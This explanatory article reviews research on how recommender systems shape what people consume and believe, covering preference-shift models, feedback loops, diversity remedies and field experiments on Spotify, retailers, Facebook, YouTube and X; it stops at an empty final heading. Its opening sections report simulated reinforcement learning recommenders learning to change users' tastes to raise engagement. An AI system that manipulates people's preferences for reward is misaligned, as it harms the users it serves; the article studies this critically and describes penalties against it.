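*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) introduces the term "user tampering" for this problem. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which map what a system can affect and how those effects lead to its reward. One path runs from the recommendation to the user's preferences, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering can't simply remove this path. They also simulated a media service that used Q-learning, a standard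 method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The system learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users who became more polarised after exposure to opposing views, an effect that an earlier study had found on social media. He then examined deliberate manipulation by giving simulated recommenders rewards that encouraged them to polarise or depolarise users. He wrote that his thesis wasn't meant to prove that such tampering was happening, or even that it was possible with the methods of the time.

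### A penalty for unsafe shifts

Before releasing a recommender, a company could try to estimate how it would change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this and to train recommenders that avoid suspicious changes. They defined "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and penalised departures from them, so they didn't have to define a bad change. One safe shift was no change at all. The other was the change a person would undergo with random recommendations, which they used as a stand-in for how tastes develop naturally.

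The training objective adds up the value of each chosen item according to three versions of the person: as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. If random recommendations would not have changed the person's taste in the example above, balanced content scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 a step, or 15 in total. Sensational content scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 a step for three steps and 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4 a step for the other seven, or 12.5 in total. The far-sighted system now picks balanced content.

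Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. In two regions of the circle, the users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows the average total value of what 1,000 simulated users chose over a session, judged by each version of their tastes:

| Recommender | Current taste | Original taste | Taste after random recommendations |
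|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but users would have got no value from what they chose, judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so a short planning horizon does not guarantee that tastes stay the same. The penalty largely prevented the change, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised far-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would be unlikely to overlook it.

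These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the users change, which a real company would have to learn from its logs. The researchers trained a model on past recommendations and choices, under an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and used it in place of the simulated users. A recommender trained without the penalty had a true score of 3.36 on the three measures combined, but the learned model estimated 7.17. For the penalised recommender, the true score was 15.52 and the estimate 15.15. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the harmful one's score at more than twice its true value.

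### Preferences that follow the recommendations

In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, every recommendation moves the user a little. A person's preferences *p* and an item *q* are both vectors of length 1, and their dot product measures how much the person likes the item. After each recommendation,

new *p* = *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1

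where η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and they move further when they feel more strongly.

Suppose the first number measures interest in jazz and the second interest in folk, and a listener starts at (0.6, 0.8). The service plays them pure jazz, (1, 0), with η = 0.5. Their rating for the track is 0.6, so the formula gives (0.9, 0.8), which rescales to (0.75, 0.66). After a second jazz track they are at (0.86, 0.51), and after ten their interest in jazz is above 0.99 and they have almost no interest in folk.

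Maximising ratings is therefore nearly trivial in this model, because the service can choose anything the person likes even slightly and repeat it until they love it. The service doesn't need to know much about them and, like Carroll's short-sighted recommender, it can shift their tastes without planning ahead.

Dean and Morgenstern think a more interesting goal is to recommend things people like while leaving their preferences roughly where they started. Their solution is to mix items whose effects cancel out. The listener at (0.6, 0.8) likes an item at (−0.28, 0.96) exactly as much as pure jazz, and it pulls their taste equally hard in the opposite direction. A balanced mix of the two keeps the listener close to their original taste. To do this, the service needs a varied enough stock and must know the person's initial preferences. The second requirement is awkward because the service learns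 about preferences by recommending things, and its recommendations change those preferences.

### How much of this applies to real services

These results show what can happen if people respond as the models assume. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to give a reinforcement learning system an incentive to change users' tastes, and they acknowledge that not all real services create that incentive. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

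Different assumptions about how people's tastes change can even reverse the conclusion. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses long-term planning to counter filter bubbles. A language model first selects categories of content, avoiding those the person has recently seen too often, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning then picks items within them. In a simulator built from real interaction logs, this led to more long-term satisfaction than other reinforcement learning methods. Long-term planning gives a system an incentive to offer variety if people tire of repetition, but to narrow their tastes if they grow fonder of whatever they see, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations.

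The systems that companies describe also optimise mainly for short-term rewards. YouTube's model counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it excluded any reward that came months after a change in a user's political outlook. In the music system, a reward 22 tracks later counts for a tenth as much as an immediate one. GenPage's reward covers a single page. Any incentive to change the user in these systems would concern tastes that change quickly, such as a craving for one more video of the same kind.

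But the choice of reward can still make longer-term effects matter. GenRec's weights favour viewing associated with members returning to Netflix, and Netflix uses live experiments to tune GenPage's rewards to match long-term satisfaction. If some shows brought people back by changing their tastes, such rewards could favour those shows even though the software doesn't plan ahead. Neither Netflix paper reports a test for this.

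### Which changes count as manipulation

Even if we could perfectly measure how a recommender changes people, we would still have to decide which changes are wrong. Someone who comes to love opera through a music service's recommendations may be grateful for the change. A service that aimed to keep everyone's preferences fixed would have prevented it. Carroll and colleagues accept this, so they included natural change among their safe shifts, but random recommendations are a questionable guide to what is natural. If most of a service's stock is sensational, a random selection from it will be mostly sensational too.

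Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise the random baseline too, and argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They think a system also needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe service that gradually changed his taste would be helping him. But it would be wrong for the service to strengthen aaste for cake in someone who was trying to give up sweets.

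People generally welcome changes to their preferences that they bring about themselves, for example by studying a subject, and object when someone else changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender which could predict an item's effect on a person's preferences should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred from a few evenings' viewing that someone loved 1970s musicals, that person could confirm this or tell the service to treat those evenings as an anomaly.

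This proposal depends on predictions that researchers have so far tested mainly on simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also point out that meta-preferences, though more stable than ordinary preferences, can change. A recommender could therefore first shift what people want to want and then get their sincere consent to the rest, though nobody knows how easy that would be.

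## Feedback loops and ways to restore variety

A recommender can narrow what people see just by retraining on its own logs, even if it doesn't plan ahead or have any incentive to change their tastes. The logs record people's reactions only to the items it showed them, and De Pasquale and colleagues call the resulting distortion exposure bias.

### One lucky like

Suppose a music service adds two equally good songs, A and B. Any listener has a 10% chance of liking either one. The service plays each song to five people. A gets one like, which is slightly lucky, and B gets none, which happens to 59% of songs this good. The service then estimates each song's appeal:

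estimate = (likes + 1) ÷ (plays + 10)

Like regularisation, this formula pulls the estimates for songs with little data towards the average, which is 10% here. After each retraining, the service plays the song with the higher estimate to the next 100 people. In this example, exactly 10 of them like it.

| Retraining | A: plays | A: likes | A: estimate | B: plays | B: likes | B: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
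| First | 5 | 1 | 0.133 | 5 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Second | 105 | 11 | 0.104 | 5 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Third | 205 | 21 | 0.102 | 5 | 0 | 0.067 |

By the third retraining, the estimate for A is almost exactly right. The estimate for B is a third too low and will stay there unless A has an unusually bad run, because B otherwise gets no more plays. The table could look the same even if B were twice as good as A, since one in three songs that good would also get no likes from their first five listeners.

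Popularity bias grows in the same way. A now has 21 likes and B has none, so a collaborative filter that uses these logs will find many listeners who like A and recommend it to people with similar tastes.

### What one boosted video changed

An experiment on a Chinese short-video service with over 400 million daily users suggests that such gaps in the data matter in practice. In spring 2022, the service ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the software raised the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, its late-night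 use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The service had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people, so it had little evidence of whether those people would like them. Their reactions to the boosted clip provided some evidence, and the software changed their later feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the other group's, while the share of car videos was 1.8% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

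The explanation is plausible but not certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% over those weeks, much less than gaming. The researchers also can't rule out that the clips made people like the whole service more, although viewing of live streams, which the boosted recommender doesn't select, didn't change.

### A simulated loop over two years

Few researchers can follow a real service through many rounds of retraining, so most study feedback loops in simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, built a simulation from two sets of real records. The first covers Amazon purchases by 1,021 people from a set of 1,448 items, and the second covers 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists.

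The first six months of each record served to train and test the recommender. The software then simulated the next two years day by day. Each simulated person made as many choices on a given day as the real person had, and made each choice in one of two ways:

- **Following the recommender.** With probability η (eta), the adoption rate, the person picked from a list of 20 recommended items. Items with higher scores were more likely picks.
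- **Choosing alone.** With probability 1 − η, the person picked from a separate set of items. Globally popular items made up 40% of this set, the person's own past favourites another 40%, and random items new to them the remaining 20%. A formula gave each item a value based on its popularity, a bonus for rarity and some random noise. How strictly the person kept to the highest values depended on how readily the real person had tried new things.

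At the end of each simulated month, the recommender retrained on the choices so far. The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight algorithms, running each combination five times. Six of the algorithms were forms of collaborative filtering, including a neighbour method based on comparing items, Bayesian Personalised Ranking and several neural networks. The other two were hybrids that also used information about people and items.

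They mainly used the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly a person's choices were spread across the items in their history. Someone who has played four artists five times each has a Gini of 0, while someone who has played one artist 17 times and three others once each has a Gini of 0.6. The team also calculated a collective Gini from each item's total sales or plays. They measured how alike two people were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen.

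At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening much more evenly. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was small and varied by algorithm, but sales became more concentrated overall. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. With three of the algorithms, the average similarity between shoppers more than doubled. On Last.fm, it rose by 15% at most.

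However, when the researchers followed each adoption rate over time, individual Gini coefficients rose throughout the two years on both datasets, which means that people's choices became less even. The adoption rate mainly determined the starting level. Both results can hold if, for example, the average Gini rises from 0.3 to 0.5 among people who rarely follow recommendations and from 0.2 to 0.4 among those who often do. A researcher who compares only the final values will conclude that recommendations diversify people's choices, even though both groups' choices have become less diverse.

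Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows individuals' choices. But they report this narrowing at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody took a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The rule for choosing without a recommendation also favours repeats, because 40% of the options come from the person's own favourites.

The measure also makes the result harder to interpret. If the listener with four equally played artists tries a fifth one once, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.15, although most people would call that broadening. A rising Gini shows that plays are becoming less evenly spread across artists, which can happen while someone is still discovering new music.

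### The diversity paradox

Earlier research had described a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations broaden each person's choices while making everyone's choices more alike. Suppose one person buys only tea, another only cocoa and a third only juice. A shop recommends coffee to all three, and each switches half of their purchases to it. Each person now buys two kinds of drink instead of one, but their purchases, which did not overlap before, are now half coffee.

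The same team had reported this pattern a few months earlier in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which used only the Amazon data and found that the loop broadened individual purchases while concentrating demand. Their 2026 paper attributes the broadening largely to comparing adoption rates at a single moment. The concentration is better supported, because Amazon sales became more concentrated both as adoption increased and as time passed.

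These results depend on how the simulated people behave. They follow recommendations at a fixed rate, whatever their quality. They can't tire of an item, buy more because the shop has improved or leave because it has got worse. The researchers also kept only people who were active in at least three months of each year, so the results provide little evidence about occasional customers.

### Re-ranking for variety

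Researchers have proposed many remedies for the distortions that these loops amplify, but few have tested them over time. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tried a remedy over repeated retraining or on live users. They also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed later.

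One of the simplest is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and summaries. It fills a list one place at a time, always adding the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

Suppose a service has three films to offer. Two are thrillers with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.85, and their similarity to each other is 0.9. The third is a comedy with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to either thriller. The more relevant thriller ranks first. With λ = 0.7, the other thriller then scores 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 and the comedy scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the comedy ranks second. With λ = 0.8, the thriller would rank second, with 0.50 to the comedy's 0.46. Choosing the comedy adds variety but lowers the relevance of the second film from 0.85 to 0.6. How many clicks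 are lost as a result depends on the service, and the live tests described below used other methods.

A determinantal point process scores whole lists instead of single additions. As *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains, it makes the probability of choosing a list proportional to the determinant of a matrix that combines the items' quality and similarity. For a list of two items, the determinant is

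quality₁² × quality₂² × (1 − similarity²)

If relevance is used as the measure of quality, the two thrillers have a determinant of 0.11, while the first thriller and the comedy have one of 0.29, so the mixed pair is 2.6 times as likely to be chosen. Two identical items always have a determinant of 0, whatever their quality. Software can search for the list with the highest determinant. It can also draw lists at random according to their probabilities, so that people see a different selection when they refresh the page.

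*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of random draws on pass Culture, an app through which the French government gives young people credit for books, films, concerts and other culture. The government wants to broaden their habits, but many spend the credit on things they already know. The software took the 1,000 best matches for each user and drew 60 varied ones. Over ten days, with about 130,000 users per group, the recommendations scored 12.1% higher on a scale that gives points for categories, venues and genres new to the user, but the click rate dropped from 0.54% to 0.34%. Leaving personal relevance out of the draw lowered the click rate further, to 0.29%, and added only a little more variety.

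Most companies would not accept losing more than a third of clicks. A public programme might, if more teenagers went to the theatre as a result, but the test measured the variety of what users were offered, not of what they booked.

### Matching a person's mix of interests

Calibration aims to match the mix of recommendations to each person's own history. In an example from Harald Steck, a Netflix researcher who introduced the idea in 2018, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. A system that picks the ten films with the highest predicted relevance may recommend ten romances, because for each place on the list, a romance is more likely to suit the person than an action film.

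Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, give the usual rule, which is to choose the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × Σ *p* log(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *p* is a genre's share of the person's history and *q* is its share of the list. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the shares match and grows as they move apart. To avoid dividing by zero, the software mixes 1% of *p* into *q*.

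Suppose every romance has a predicted relevance of 0.7 for this person and every action film 0.3:

| List of ten films | Total relevance | Divergence | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 7.0 | 1.13 | 2.93 | −0.32 |
| 9 romance, 1 action | 6.6 | 0.15 | 3.23 | 0.53 |
| 8 romance, 2 action | 6.2 | 0.03 | 3.09 | 0.60 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 5.8 | 0 | 2.90 | 0.58 |

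The first action film removes most of the penalty, so even λ = 0.9 gives a list with only two action films. To reach the full 30%, a service has to put almost all the weight on calibration.

Variety can also follow from a better definition of accuracy. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) assumes that the person will watch only one film and wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on the rest. A list of ten romances is useless on three evenings in ten. The list's value on any evening is the value of its best film in the right genre, and each extra film in a genre raises that value by less. If the films' values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the first romance adds 0.7 to the list's expected value, the second adds 0.7 ÷ 2 and the third 0.7 ÷ 3. Action films add 0.3, 0.3 ÷ 2, 0.3 ÷ 3 and so on. The ten largest additions come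 from seven romances and three action films, so the best list of ten has exactly Steck's mix, without a separate reward for variety.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers on calibration and found only one live test. The test matched the popularity of the recommended items, rather than their genre, to each user's past choices, and it promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. That is encouraging, but one test can't show that calibration can generally be done without losing clicks.

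Calibration can also reduce variety. If someone has watched only romances, a calibrated list contains only romances. Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to each other, has tested a similar policy. In *PCap*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first limited how many candidates from any one product category could reach the ranking model. These limits didn't depend on a person's range of interests. They raised the number of listings people viewed by 0.31%, but had no significant effect on clicks or on conversations between buyers and sellers.

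The team then loosened the limits for people who had clicked on few categories and tightened them for people who had clicked on many. Compared with the first version, clicks rose by 0.23% and visits by 0.17%. Beyond the first page, variety fell by 1.05% for the people with the narrowest interests and rose by 0.25% for those with the broadest. Yuan and colleagues treat clicking on few categories as a sign that people prefer a narrow feed, but some of those people may have clicked on few because the feed had shown them few.

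### Exploration

Exploration can correct a score that is too low for lack of data, whereas re-ranking can only bring forward items that already have decent scores. LinUCB explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty, while Thompson sampling replaces each estimate with a random draw from the range of values consistent with the data. In the example of the two songs, A's 205 plays keep its draws close to 0.10, while B's draws vary widely. With a standard statistical model of the uncertainty, B would have the higher draw for about 23 of the next 100 listeners after the third retraining. Those listeners would hear B, and its estimate could start to recover.

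Companies have found the benefits of exploration hard to measure. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary live experiments often show no gain or even a loss. One reason is that recommending items of uncertain appeal tends to reduce engagement at first. Another is that if exploration in one group uncovers a good video, the service can also recommend it to the comparison group, which then shares the benefit.

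To prevent this, the Google researchers divided both the users and the videos of a large short-video service into groups, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. One group's feed reserved some places for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete with the rest. Over three months, about 50% more videos became successful in the group with reserved places than in the other, whether success was defined as 10,000 further positive reactions or 10 million.

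In another experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the stock of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of these users who had a satisfying visit each day fell, and the gap between them and other users widened over time. Su and colleagues infer that a larger stock of discoverable videos makes people more satisfied. This is reasonable, but it assumes that adding videos helps if removing them hurts, and they note that the benefit may level off. They later added a form of Thompson sampling to the ranking model for six weeks. People reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

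Exploration can burden users less when the system chooses exploratory items better. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which the system showed fewer exploratory items, but people were more satisfied with them and the pool of items it could recommend still grew.

Even so, later stages of a recommender can undo exploration. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a video service that used a language model to suggest new interests for each person. Videos for those interests appeared 40.91% less often than videos for established interests because the ranking model gave them low scores, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did appear. The ranking model may have scored unfamiliar topics too low, though the low scores could also explain part of the result, since only the most promising videos for new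 interests were shown.

Several other live tests found no trade-off between variety and engagement. In *NEXT* (2026), a service with about 100 million users added a model that interprets video content, and both viewing time and the number of different videos shown rose by about 0.5%. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports that a retrieval method designed to reduce popularity bias raised likes, shares and similar actions by 0.08% and the diversity of what people engaged with by 0.30%. *DEGR* (2026) reports that a new ranking system on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD raised the click rate by 1.22% with a rule that kept its exploration varied, and by 0.72% without that rule.

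These results are consistent with the heavy losses at pass Culture. The first two systems also chose items in a new way, so their engagement might have risen even if variety hadn't. The pass Culture app made a much larger change to an otherwise unchanged system. Companies are also more likely to publish tests that went well.

### When popularity is deserved

All these remedies risk holding back items that are popular because they are good. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach raise this concern about news, where calibration could suppress a major story for a reader who has mostly chosen obscure ones.

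Total plays or sales don't show how much of an item's success was deserved and how much came from early luck. The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2006, found evidence of both. They let people download unknown songs in several separate groups, and each person could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and far less popular in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

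Exploration handles this objection better than a permanent limit on popular items, because it gives an unknown item a trial, and people's reactions then determine how widely it is shown. On the short-video service that Su's team studied, videos got no further help after their trial. Those that did well reached large and small audiences in much the same proportions as successful videos in the group without exploration. Some became hits, so the service can still end up with a few very popular videos, but more videos have had a chance to compete.

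## What experiments on real services have found

A field experiment tests recommendations on real people instead of simulated ones. Researchers randomly divide a service's users into groups and change what some of them see, so any later difference between the groups should be due to that change.

These experiments address three separate questions: whether personalisation narrows what people consume, whether it changes what they believe, and whether a different ranking would do better. Either of the first two effects can occur without the other. For example, someone may end up listening only to true crime podcasts without voting any differently, and a feed may change a reader's opinion about a war while showing them a wider range of accounts than before.

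### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed the two-week experiment in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Slightly under half of the subscribers saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country, so the experiment compared strong with weak personalisation.

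The strongly personalised shelf led 36% more people to play at least one podcast and raised plays per user by 29%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried podcasts.

To measure the variety of each person's listening, the researchers used Shannon entropy. It depends on the share *s* of a person's plays in each of thirteen categories, such as comedy or true crime:

entropy = −Σ *s* × ln *s*

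Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0. Someone who divides their plays equally between two categories has 0.69, and between four, 1.39. Among people who played any podcasts, listening was narrower with the personalised shelf, with average entropy 11.5% lower. Listeners also differed more from one another, by 6% on a measure of how far each person's mix of categories is from the average mix.

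The figure of 11.5% leaves out people who played nothing. Because the personalised shelf led more people to start listening, the two sets of listeners weren't strictly comparable. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and found a drop of 11.3%. When they instead counted everyone, assigning an entropy of 0 to those who played nothing, average variety rose by 21%. Both results are correct, because personalisation got more people to listen but narrowed the range played by those who would have listened anyway.

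Plays that began on the home screen were 17.7% less varied with the personalised shelf. Plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as with a search, were 3.3% less varied, which suggests that the recommendations also influenced what people looked for on their own. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claussen and colleagues that found a similar spillover into parts of a website that weren't personalised. The effects on Spotify shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared.

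The shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, and its contents never changed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of initial recommendations, without the feedback loop modelled in simulations. The categories were also crude, because podcast makers choose their own labels and can add several. Part of the drop in variety could be due to the personalised picks having fewer labels each.

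### Chosen songs and recommended songs

The evidence on music covers far more people but is weaker on causes. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined about 70 billion plays by over 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They separated songs people chose themselves, through searches or user-made playlists, from songs that came from personalised playlists, curated playlists or automatic radio stations.

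Entropy ignores how similar items are. Calculated over songs, it gives the same score to someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Anderson and colleagues instead used song embeddings learned from 850 million playlists. For each person, they averaged the vectors of the songs played, then calculated the mean cosine similarity between those songs and the average vector. A lower score means more varied listening. Two songs with identical vectors give a score of 1, while two with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71.

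By this measure, the songs people chose themselves were almost always more varied than the songs the service chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to shift from algorithmic listening towards their own playlists.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrow taste, because people may use an automatic radio station when they want more of the same and search when they are curious. The study also found that people with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than equally active people with narrow ones. If variety keeps people subscribing, a recommender tuned to maximise this week's plays could lose the company customers. But variety may not be the cause, since keen music lovers may be more likely both to listen widely and to stay.

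### Online shops

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The experiment involved 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations, but 124,770 saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and another 137,167 saw a version based on purchases. Both panels used collaborative filtering that compares items.

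Both recommendation panels concentrated the shop's sales. Without recommendations, the most popular of several hundred product subcategories accounted for 2.2% of purchases; with the purchase-based panel, the top subcategory accounted for 5.6%. The share of the top five rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Niche products sold more than without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

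There was no clear sign that individuals bought a narrower range. With the purchase-based panel, people more often combined purchases from different subcategories, but different people branched out into the same subcategories. This is the diversity paradox on a real website. The evidence about individuals is weak, though, because only 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most buyers bought only one item, which is too few to show whether their purchases became less varied.

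A later experiment at Wayfair, an American online retailer of furniture and home goods, had the opposite effect on popular products. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports the experiment, which followed nine million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. Zuber worked at Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products ranked according to their own browsing history, so someone who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see blue chairs first. The others saw Wayfair's bestseller ranking.

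In the dining chair category, shoppers with personalised rankings bought products whose past revenue was 6% lower on average. Sellers with below-median revenue earned 20% more. In the personalised rankings, the fifty most popular chairs had a median position of 74, on the second page. The median chair from a smaller seller moved up 241 positions.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports another large randomised experiment, in which purchases were 2.4% higher with personalised rankings than with a bestseller list. Shoppers also seemed to like what they bought. Those with personalised rankings were 2% to 4% more likely to buy from the same category again after a month or more. They were 10% less likely to return items the software had personalised for them, but no less likely to return other items. The evidence on returns is weaker than the evidence on repeat purchases, because the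 experiment randomly assigned the rankings but shoppers chose which items to buy.

The Canadian and Wayfair experiments compared personalisation with different baselines, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Suppose a shop's most popular lamp accounts for 10% of lamp sales when shoppers browse unaided, 30% when everyone sees the same bestseller list and 20% with personalised recommendations. Personalisation then concentrates sales compared with unaided browsing but spreads them out compared with the bestseller list. The algorithms and products also differed, so the baseline may not be the whole explanation.

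### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments on political beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta. In the main one, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, more than 20,000 people on each platform took part for three months. The researchers gave some of them chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. These people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

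A companion experiment tested the filter bubble idea more directly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This didn't measurably change their attitudes either.

Around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures that included changes to Facebook's ranking meant to reduce misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures made the ranked feed in the main experiment look better than it normally would. The comparison between the two randomly chosen groups is still valid, but it applies to the ranking Meta used during those unusual few months. The letter doesn't show that people's attitudes would have changed with the ordinary ranking.

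### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked and worked like YouTube and controlled what it recommended, to separate the influence of recommendations from people's own choices. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

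In the first three experiments, liberals started with a liberal video, conservatives with a conservative one, and moderates with one or the other at random. They then chose what to watch next from a list of recommendations. Some people got a slanted list, with more videos that shared the politics of the one they had just watched, while others got a balanced list, with equal numbers from each side. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence, so they couldn't avoid the extreme videos by choosing others.

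CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the University of Pennsylvania group behind the project, describes experiments in which people watched videos for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views. It reports that slanted lists of videos had limited effects, although conservatives moved slightly to the right, and that fixed sequences of videos didn't make people more extreme. People tended to pick videos that matched their existing politics, whichever list they saw.

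These results are evidence against the claim that a few slanted recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. But 23 minutes is a short time, and people who already hold an opinion on gun control have probably heard most of the arguments. A slanted series of videos on a subject they have never thought about could have a larger effect.

### Turning X's algorithm on

The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested what happens when people used to a ranked feed lose it. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people used to a chronological feed switch to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to keep to one feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. X had no part in the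 study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one.

This amounts to two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

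| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

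All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions on policy and current events. That is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb, but it appeared after only seven weeks. Neither switch changed which party people supported or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel about their own party and the other one.

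The attitude changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference.

### Why turning it off didn't reverse the effect

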